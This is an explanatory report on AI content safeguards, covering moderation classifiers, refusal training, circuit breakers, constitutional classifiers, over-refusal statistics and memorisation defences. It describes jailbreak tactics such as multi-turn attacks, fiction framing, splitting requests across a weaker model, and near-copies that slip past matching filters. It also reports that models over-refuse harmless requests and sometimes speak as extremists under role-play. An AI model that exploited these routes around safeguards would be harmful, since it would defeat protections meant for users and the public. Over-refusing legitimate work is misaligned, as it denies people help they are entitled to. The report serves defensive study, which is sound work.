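OpenAI's moderation models give separate scores for hate, harassment and sexual content. Google's ShieldGemma covers hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit text and dangerous content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead classifies text against a written policy that the developer supplies with it, so a publisher of romance novels and a school could apply different rules without training a model. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for classifying content and advises against using it as a chatbot.

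The table compares these models with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which protect its own chatbots.

| Classifier | Hate | Sexual content | Weapons | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meta, though developers can adapt them |
| OpenAI's moderation models | Yes | Yes | Advice on obtaining them | OpenAI |
| ShieldGemma | Yes | Yes | As part of "dangerous content" | Google |
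| gpt-oss-safeguard | If the policy covers it | If the policy covers it | If the policy covers it | The developer who uses it |
| Constitutional classifiers | No | No | Yes | Anthropic |

Input classifiers must judge a request without seeing the reply, which is hard when a novelist and a jailbreaker may ask for the same scene. Harassment is also hard to recognise because a message that looks harmless to a stranger may frighten the person it targets. A survey by Zhang and colleagues found that most research dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label, rather than harassment.

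### Refusal training

Refusal training has to cover requests in forms the developer didn't think of. One way to do this is to train the model on jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, that write prompts meant to defeat OpenAI's chatbots. OpenAI took half the prompts in its jailbreak test from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers it was trained against.

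Astra refused a high share of the prompts in the main jailbreak test, more than the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat biased in Astra's favour, because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models. In a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. The main test covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so it doesn't measure how well the training works against jailbreaks for hateful or sexual text.

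Another approach teaches the model to reason about the rules. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment*:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning about the policy before it replies.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
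4. In reinforcement learning, a grader that can see the policy scores new replies.

OpenAI trained o1 this way, and it resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests. The method seems well suited to hate and sexual content, where the rules have many exceptions. A model that works through the policy can recognise that a journalist is quoting a slur, whereas one that has only learned to avoid slurs may refuse the request. But more recent evidence on reasoning and jailbreaks is mixed, as described above.

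### Methods that act on internal activity

Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop a model from finishing harmful text even after a jailbreak has defeated its refusal training. At each layer, a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers. Let h be that list in the original model and h′ the list in the model during training. The method minimises

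- ReLU(cos(h′, h)) on harmful examples;
- ‖h′ − h‖² on harmless examples.

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first term therefore pushes the model's activity on harmful text away from its original state, and the model usually breaks off into nonsense. The second term keeps its activity on harmless text the same. Training targets the harmful text itself, so the developer doesn't need to predict how an attacker will phrase the request.

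Across a range of attacks on HarmBench requests, the defence cut the average attack success rate on two small open models, from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Human testers soon did much better than the automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues reported that people who spread their attack over several messages succeeded on more than 70% of requests against defences of this kind.

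Circuit breakers also need examples that are clearly divided into harmful and harmless. Instructions for making nerve gas are easier to classify than the speech of a novel's racist villain, which may be nearly identical to a real hateful post.

Other methods read the internal activity without changing it. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and triggers an alert if the total is high. This takes very little extra compute, since the model has to compute h anyway. OpenAI added classifiers of internal activity for GPT-5.6, aimed at cyberattacks, and Anthropic lists real-time probes among the safeguards it uses in production.

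### Output classifiers

An output classifier checks the model's output, so it can catch an explicit story or image even if the request looked innocent. It can check the whole reply once it is finished, which makes the user wait, or check the text as it is generated. Checking early can wrongly flag educational text, because the classifier may process a quoted slur before the criticism that follows it.

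Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check both the request and the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what is forbidden. A language model used it to write many example prompts and replies, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The team used these examples to train one classifier to screen requests and another to check each reply as the model writes it, stopping the reply if necessary.

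Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a later public challenge, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

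*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) made the system need much less computation. A simple probe screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. This version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Both systems target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could write a constitution about hate speech instead, but the results might be worse because hate speech depends more on context. A slur may be abuse, a quotation or a joke between friends, while a working recipe for a chemical weapon is forbidden in almost any context.

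The extra safeguards on the Fable models have a similar focus, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still lists cybersecurity and biology as areas they cover. The company's framework rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take attackers beyond what they could already do, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others can find them. The first criterion may explain why hate gets less attention. A jailbreak for hateful posts would rate low on it, because people can already write such posts themselves.

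### Account monitoring, age checks and bans

Some safeguards track a user's behaviour over time. OpenAI searches for misuse after conversations have ended, and it trained Astra to refuse more readily when OpenAI has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. This helps against attacks that rely on repetition, because each of 10,000 slightly altered requests may look like a typing error, but together they are easy to spot. A ban then ends the attack unless the attacker opens another account, but nobody can ban someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

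To control sexual output, a company also needs to know roughly how old its users are, which a text filter can't tell from an explicit passage. OpenAI trained Astra to apply its stricter rules for users under 18, while Anthropic offers its consumer app only to adults. Both policies depend on an accurate age check, and the reported error rate of the system planned for ChatGPT's adult mode shows that even a fairly accurate check can miss many minors.

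### Scores in the companies' system cards

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. System cards contain the most recent scores, but most of the tests don't involve jailbreaks.

OpenAI's main test for categories such as hate, harassment and sexual content uses difficult conversations based on real use. It measures how often the model's reply and actions stay within OpenAI's rules. Astra scored as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users receive forbidden text.

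The Astra card also reports that Astra's score for hate was slightly lower than Sol's on requests that combine text and images, though the difference could be due to chance. In the card's tests for users under 18, which include some adversarial examples, Astra did better than Sol on sexual content.

Anthropic tests its models with single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It counts a reply as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm requested. A second set contains requests on sensitive subjects that the model should answer. Anthropic runs both sets with and without the system prompt from its website, Claude.ai. The table combines the results for all 16 areas, so it doesn't give separate scores for hate or sexual content.

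| Model | Harmless replies, model alone | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, model alone | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies by a factor of about eleven, from 5.33% of requests to 0.47%. It also slightly increased over-refusal, as it did for every model in the table.

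Small differences between models' scores are less informative. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, and Anthropic says its grading was deliberately strict. Anthropic says drug questions were also the main reason Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, scored slightly below Opus 5. Scores can also change when the test does. On Claude.ai, Fable 5 scored 98.51% in the card for Opus 5 and 99.54% in the later card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests.

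Anthropic's longer tests are closer to a jailbreak because another Claude model plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. In the child safety tests, Opus 5 gave harmless replies to every harmful request sent on its own, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of the longer conversations. With the Claude.ai system prompt, that rose to 99%.

Anthropic staff who read the transcripts noticed weaknesses that the scores don't show. Opus 5 often answered extremist claims with law or research, but its failures clustered in requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user called it an academic or historical exercise. The fan-fiction experiments described earlier exploited a similar weakness in other models.

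Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) reported how results across its content policies as a whole had changed since the previous model. These figures don't show how often Gemini 3 Pro writes hate speech.

### Base rates and over-refusal

A filter can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose 1 message in 1,000 breaks the rules, and a filter catches 95% of those messages while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages:

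- 100 break the rules, and the filter catches 95 of them;
- 99,900 are harmless, and the filter flags 999 of them.

The filter flags 1,094 messages and is right about 95, or roughly 9%. In general, if r is the share of messages that break the rules, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

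The result depends heavily on r. In the WildChat conversations, about one user message in 19 was sexual. If all of those had broken the rules, 84% of the same filter's flags would have been correct. A filter that works well on a site full of erotica requests may therefore raise too many false alarms in an office assistant. Test sets often contain about as many harmful messages as harmless ones, so they can make a filter's flags look more reliable than they would be in use.

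Companies can reduce false flags by running every flagged message through a second filter. If that filter has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 of the 95 real violations and 10 of the 999 false flags stay flagged, so 90% of the final flags are right. In practice, two filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.

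The average rate of false flags also doesn't show whose messages are wrongly flagged. If all the false flags in the example fell on 5% of the harmless messages, the filter would wrongly block one in five messages in that group. Those messages would probably come from people who write about hate or sex for good reasons, such as novelists, historians and teachers of sex education. A teacher who wants to explain a Nazi poster has to quote it. A novelist may have a scene cut off halfway through, or receive a milder version without explanation.

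Filters can wrongly flag minority speakers more often, even when those speakers write about everyday matters. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had made similar mistakes. The HateBench study found that hate detectors also react strongly to the word "gay". A filter meant to protect a group may therefore make it harder for its members to talk about themselves.

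Refusal training causes similar errors. Röttger and colleagues (2023) wrote *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. An early Llama 2 model refused more than a third of them outright. In the HateBench rerun, OpenAI's newer models also refused friendly requests placed inside a jailbreak.

Current models do far better on the companies' own tests, as Anthropic's figures show, but those tests leave out the extra classifiers that some products use. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new safeguards on Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A less capable model answered the blocked requests. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% two months later to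 reduce false flags. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone make a weapon.

A company may reasonably accept many false flags to prevent a biological attack. Accepting that many is harder to justify when filtering erotica about adults, because a missed violation often harms nobody and a false flag can stop someone from getting help with legitimate work.

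### When attackers adapt

Researchers often test a new defence with attacks that existed before it, but a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including circuit breakers and several filters, with attacks adapted to them. Some attacks came from human testers, and others from automated methods that propose an attack, measure how close it came to succeeding and improve it. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, whereas the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them.

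Many of the twelve defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and the researchers tested them separately, not as parts of a complete commercial product. The result is therefore poor evidence of how often someone could get hate speech from a current chatbot, but it is a strong reason not to trust a defence tested only against old attacks. Hate detectors are also vulnerable to new attacks, as the simulated hate campaign in the HateBench study showed.

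Companies have started to include adaptive attackers in their own tests. In one OpenAI test, the attacker reads Astra's replies and changes its strategy over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra did better by this standard than earlier models.

Developers also reply that no safeguard has to work alone. OpenAI says its jailbreak scores cover only the model, and that classifiers and other layers in the finished product make harmful help much harder to obtain. Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect, so it pays outside testers to find jailbreaks it can fix.

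The argument is sound if the layers fail on different requests. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1% if their failures were independent. If one disguise fools all three, they could together still miss 10%. Fiction may be such a disguise, because it affects the model's judgement and can make a hateful passage look legitimate to a filter. Extra layers can also increase over-refusal. If either of two independent filters from the earlier example could block a message, they would catch 99.75% of violations but wrongly block nearly 2% of harmless messages.

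The best public evidence for layered defences comes from cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the testers built a complete working attack by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking parts and having a weaker model supply the rest.

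That approach makes less sense for hate speech or erotica, because a weak model without safeguards can usually write the whole text. Equally thorough public tests of complete products against hateful and sexual jailbreaks would show whether layered defences work as well for this content.

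## Defences against the release of memorised text

A chatbot can reproduce from memory only text that it stored during training, so developers can act earlier against the release of copyrighted text and personal data than against hate speech or erotica. They can remove the text from the training data, train the model to memorise less of it, try to erase it after training, or check each reply for it.

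### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text far more than text that appears only once in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Deleting the extra copies should therefore greatly reduce the release of memorised text.

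*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) introduces two tools for removing repeated text from training data. One deletes repeats of any run of 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. The other removes whole documents that are nearly identical to others, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

They tried the tools on four datasets, including C4, a large collection of web pages whose creators had already removed some duplicates. One 61-word sentence about wedding design still appeared more than 60,000 times. When the team trained models on the original data, the models copied more than 1% of their unprompted output from it. Removing duplicates cut this share tenfold, and the models predicted new text just as well. It also shrank the datasets by up to 19%, which made training cheaper.

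The tools miss many altered copies, and the arithmetic of the second tool shows why. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates s, the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number of different runs in the pair. It flags the pair as a possible match with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that the tool flags a pair is 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when s is 0.7 and less than 2% when s is 0.6. If a website copies a page but replaces one token in ten at random, only about 59% of the five-token runs remain intact. That makes s about 0.42, so the tool will almost never flag the pair. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that such copies have more than half the effect of exact copies on memorisation. They also tested copies with one random token inserted after every 20. These share no run of 50 tokens with the original, so the first tool would miss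 them, but they had 83% of the effect of exact copies.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much text models still memorise after their training data is deduplicated. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model trained on the deduplicated version memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original. Deduplication made no difference for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because enough altered copies remained in the data.

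Neither tool would remove personal data such as a phone number that appears on a hundred different web pages. The number is much shorter than 50 tokens, and the pages are not near-duplicates of one another.

### Scrubbing personal data and leaving out whole works

Developers can also remove personal data directly by scrubbing, in which a program tags names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details and replaces each with a placeholder. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites a test on health records in which such a program found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. Even at 97%, a dataset with a million names would keep 30,000 of them. The available programs also don't tag descriptions, which can identify a person when combined. Gender, date of birth and postal code together are enough to identify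 between 63% and 87% of people in the United States.

Scrubbing can make a model worse at legitimate work. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on medical and legal documents before and after scrubbing. General test scores fell only modestly. But on tasks that required personal data, such as editing a user-supplied document, the scrubbed medical model completed only 64.3%, while the ordinary model completed all of them. The scrubbed model kept writing placeholders instead of the personal details.

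Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) removed some people's details from the training data and retrained the model. They found that the new model could memorise details about other people that the old one had not. A company that retrains a model to honour one removal request therefore needs to test whether the new model reveals anyone's data.

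A developer can leave a copyrighted book out of the training data entirely. This is more reliable than scrubbing, since the developer knows the title and has the text to search for. But other documents still quote the book, which is presumably why Phi 4 still recited famous quotations.

### Skipping tokens during training

A developer who wants to keep a text in the training data can stop the model from learning every word of it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, call their method the goldfish loss. The loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The goldfish loss ignores some tokens:

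L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for a token that training skips and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones. It just never practises predicting them, so when it tries to recite the passage it has to guess at each gap, and one wrong guess usually sends it off course.

A model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 will recite 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If training skips every third token and the model guesses each skipped token correctly with a probability of 0.95, the figure drops to about 1%. The method is designed for long passages, and over 16 tokens the figure drops only from 98% to 75%.

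Hans and colleagues use a fixed formula to decide, from the preceding 13 tokens, whether training skips the next one, so a passage has the same gaps wherever it occurs. If tokens were skipped at random, the gaps would differ each time the passage appeared, and the model would eventually learn every word.

In one test of the method, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none when the loss skipped one token in four. The main drawback is that training needs more text. A model has to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

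Later experiments suggest that the method also works on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that skipping 2% of tokens greatly reduced memorisation in models of up to 8 billion parameters without lowering scores on standard tests. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that skipping half the tokens cut exact recall in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they had not trained on.

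The best evidence for the goldfish loss comes from Apertus, a family of open models. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers trained the models with this loss and planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data up to 128 times each. When they gave the models the start of a passage, the continuations resembled the originals no more than unrelated books did.

Of the 10,672 passages, 22 were exceptions. All came from classics such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which appear online in many versions. Websites break the lines in different places, and a single extra line break changes which tokens training skips, so the model can learn from one version a word that was skipped in another. Those texts are free to copy, but the same could happen with a popular modern novel that fans quote in slightly different forms.

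The method gives weaker protection to short pieces of personal data. If a phone number takes up four tokens and training skips one token in four, there is a 32% chance that it skips none of them. If the number also appears after different text on other pages, training skips different tokens there, and the model may learn the rest of the number.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only method here with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record removed. Training involves some randomness, so either dataset could produce many different models. Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes S,

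Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

At ε = 2, one protected record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 7.4, apart from δ. Suppose a model trained without a woman's record has a one in ten billion chance of answering a certain prompt with her ten-digit phone number, which is no better than a random guess. Adding her record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ. The limit applies to the model's weights, so it holds for any jailbreak.

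In ordinary training, each example in a batch contributes an adjustment to the model's weights, and the weights change by the average of these adjustments. With differential privacy, the developer caps the size of each example's adjustment and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, but the model can still learn patterns that many examples share.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with a billion parameters, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than a person, a book or a fact.

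The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate record, but information often appears in several sequences. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the limit grows from a factor of 7.4 to a factor of about 1.2 million (7.4⁷). An 80,000-word novel fills about 100 sequences, not counting quotations from it in other documents. The formal guarantee is therefore close to worthless for a famous book or a widely published phone number, although the model may still memorise little in practice.

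Sinha and colleagues also ran the 50-token test on about a million of VaultGemma's training passages and found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text.

The price was quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests, with GPT-2, from 2019, for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
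| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from other improvements in that newer model. But the large drop in trivia performance is expected, because noise that hides a private fact also hides a public fact that few pages mention.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma states falsehoods instead of saying less. They had several models write encyclopaedia articles from a title and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma. Further tests showed that the noise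 added during training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A model trained this way might therefore leak fewer real phone numbers but invent more.

They also taught GPT-2 made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε at 13 or below, GPT-2 failed to learn a fact even after seeing it 900 times. This probably overstates the problem for large models, because VaultGemma learned some trivia at a much stricter setting. Its training batches of about 500,000 sequences make it easier for a common fact to stand out from the noise.

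Developers can also limit differential privacy to fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorised earlier. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models this way on court cases, emails and health reviews, and could still extract about 3% of the personal details. They point out that the method is better at hiding who contributed a record than who the record is about. If ten colleagues each mention Jane Doe's illness in an email, removing any one email changes little, and the model can still learn that she is ill.

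### Unlearning

Developers often learn that a text is a problem only after training, when an author sues or someone asks the company to delete their data. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that text, but this can cost as much as the original training. Unlearning methods are meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the finished model.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made a well-known attempt to remove specific books from a trained model in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They trained a copy of a Llama 2 chat model further on the Harry Potter novels, then compared the two models' predictions to find words specific to the books. They then fine-tuned the original to predict ordinary words in those places, so that it would continue a sentence about Harry as if he were any other boy. The fine-tuned model seemed to retain little of the stories, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

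A few months later, Lynch and colleagues tested the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as it had before unlearning. The original tests had mostly measured what the model wrote when prompted in familiar ways, which is weak evidence about what its weights contain.

Researchers then built benchmarks to make such claims easier to check. In *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a tester trains a model on facts about 200 invented authors, has it unlearn some of those facts, and compares it with a model that never saw them. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried came close to matching that model. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests the unlearning of Harry Potter novels and news articles on six measures, including exact recall, knowledge of the content and general ability. Most of the eight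 methods tested reduced exact recall, but many damaged the model's other abilities, and they performed badly when given a series of unlearning requests.

A model can also start reproducing text again after unlearning seemed to remove it. One cause is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase these changes. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.62 to 0.64, for example, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.6 either way. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after quantisation to four bits per weight.

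Further training can also bring back memorised text that a defence had suppressed. Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an unlearned model on general information about the Harry Potter series, and it began to recite passages from the novels again. The fine-tuning text did not contain those passages, so they must have remained in the weights. Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned commercial models on other material and recovered book text that refusal training had suppressed.

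Further training can accidentally make memorised text easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses, each of which appeared once. Some addresses that they couldn't extract at first became extractable after the model had trained on other people's details, usually because the later text contained the same names. When the team removed that text, only 10 of 177 such addresses still emerged. A company that updates a model regularly would therefore have to repeat its tests after each update.

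### Refusals and matching filters

A company can try to stop a model from outputting memorised text that is still in its weights. Refusal training doesn't change what the model could recite, and repeated attempts got past it in the book experiments. Matching filters compare the reply with a collection of protected text, so they don't depend on how the user worded the request.

Comparing every reply with a whole library would be too slow. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe a faster way:

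1. The developer cuts the protected text into overlapping runs of, say, ten tokens.
2. A formula converts each run into several positions in a long row of zeros, and the program changes those positions to ones. The result is called a Bloom filter.
3. As the model writes, the program converts each new run of ten tokens in the same way. If any of its positions still holds a zero, the run isn't in the collection. If all hold ones, it almost certainly is.
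4. The program then blocks the reply, or makes the model choose a different next word.

The filter never misses a run that is in the collection, and it takes up little space. A filter that stored only the frequently repeated runs in an 800-gigabyte dataset took up 1.6 gigabytes.

Companies use several filters of this kind. GitHub's Copilot, which suggests computer code, has a setting that blocks suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Microsoft's Azure offers a filter that detects known lyrics, recipes and articles. Google's Gemini can return an empty reply labelled "recitation", along with the title of the book it was about to quote. Liu and colleagues triggered this check with *Twilight*, *The Kite Runner* and other novels, which lowered some of their results for Gemini. They conclude that Google must keep copies of these books in the system that runs Gemini. Google must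 keep some record of them, but it could consist of fingerprints that nobody could turn back into a readable book.

Ippolito and colleagues argue that blocking exact matches gives false assurance. If a model reproduces a 1,000-word passage but changes every tenth word, the longest unbroken match is nine words, so a filter for ten-word matches would not detect it. A reader would still recognise the passage, and near-verbatim recall would be 90%.

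In experiments, models produced near-copies of memorised text without being told to. Copilot's output got past its filter when it contained small spelling mistakes or changes to capital letters or spacing. Requests for the same code in another style, for example with different variable names, also got past the filter. With a perfect filter blocking memorised runs of ten tokens, GPT-Neo often swapped in a synonym or altered the punctuation, then continued with the memorised text. Counting near-copies as well as exact copies increased the share of test passages classed as memorised, at most doubling it.

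Matching shorter runs of text would catch more of these copies but would also block common phrases. A filter could allow for small differences, as plagiarism software does, but it would then flag more legitimate text. Even a filter that matches text perfectly can't distinguish a pirated page from a quotation in a book review unless it also checks length and context. These tests date from 2022, and companies may have improved their filters since.

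### Comparing the methods

The last column covers only the studies described in this report.

| Method | What the developer must know in advance | Guarantee | Main cost | Tested against jailbreaks on a deployed system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Nothing about which text is sensitive | None | Very little | No |
| Scrubbing | Which kinds of personal data to look for | None for details the program misses | Worse results on tasks that need personal data | No |
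| Leaving out works | Which works to exclude | None if other pages quote them | Lost knowledge | No |
| Goldfish loss | Nothing about which text is sensitive | None | A third more training text when skipping one token in four | No |
| Differential privacy | What counts as one record | A limit on each record's effect, whatever the attack | Much lower quality | No |
| Unlearning | Exactly what to forget | None without retraining | Some loss of general ability | No |
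| Refusal training | Which requests to decline | None | Over-refusal | Yes, and attacks succeeded |
| Matching filters | The protected text | Blocks exact matches above a set length | Some blocked quotations | Yes, and near-copies got through |

Developers can combine these methods, which makes sense for a novel. Removing duplicates and skipping tokens during training would leave less of the text in the weights, and a matching filter could catch long passages that the model still reproduces.

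Phone numbers are harder to protect. A chatbot may find one by web search or make one up, and changing the training data would prevent neither. A phone number is also too short to trigger a filter that looks for 150 matching characters. A company could check every reply against a list of numbers that people have asked it to withhold, but the list would itself be a collection of private data. Storing simple fingerprints of the numbers would not solve this, because anyone who stole the list could fingerprint all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and see which matched.

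## How much these outputs matter and who is responsible for them

People often play down jailbroken output on the grounds that the user caused it and that the same material is available elsewhere. Others treat even a minor jailbreak as a warning that the model could be made to do something much worse. Each of these three arguments holds for some kinds of output but not others.

### "The user did it"

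This argument has three premises:

1. The model would not have produced the output without a deliberate effort to defeat its safeguards.
2. Someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard is responsible for the result.
3. If the user is responsible, the developer is not.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times* lawsuit against it. It argued that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", had needed tens of thousands of attempts, and had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. The newspaper's lawyers replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

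If OpenAI's count of the attempts is right, ordinary readers seldom saw such output. But however many attempts it took, the newspaper supplied only the openings of articles, and the model produced the rest.

The first premise did not hold in a German case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Part of OpenAI's defence was that the user was responsible, according to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026).

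On 11 November 2025 the Munich court largely ruled for GEMA. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had designed and trained the model, and because the model controlled the output far more than the user did (HÄRTING, *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*). However, the court accepted that control could pass to a user who had provoked the output (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*), so a jailbreak might have changed the result.

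The evidence was weaker than researchers would normally accept. They usually require a match of about 37 words. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, one output matched 25 consecutive words of a song and another just over 70, but some matched as few as 15 and included invented lines. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court compared the outputs with lyrics in the training data and ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex.

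That reasoning is convincing for a 70-word match but weaker for a 15-word one. Still, a tester who asks for a particular song and gets 15 of its words has better evidence than one who searches a million outputs for any 15-word match.

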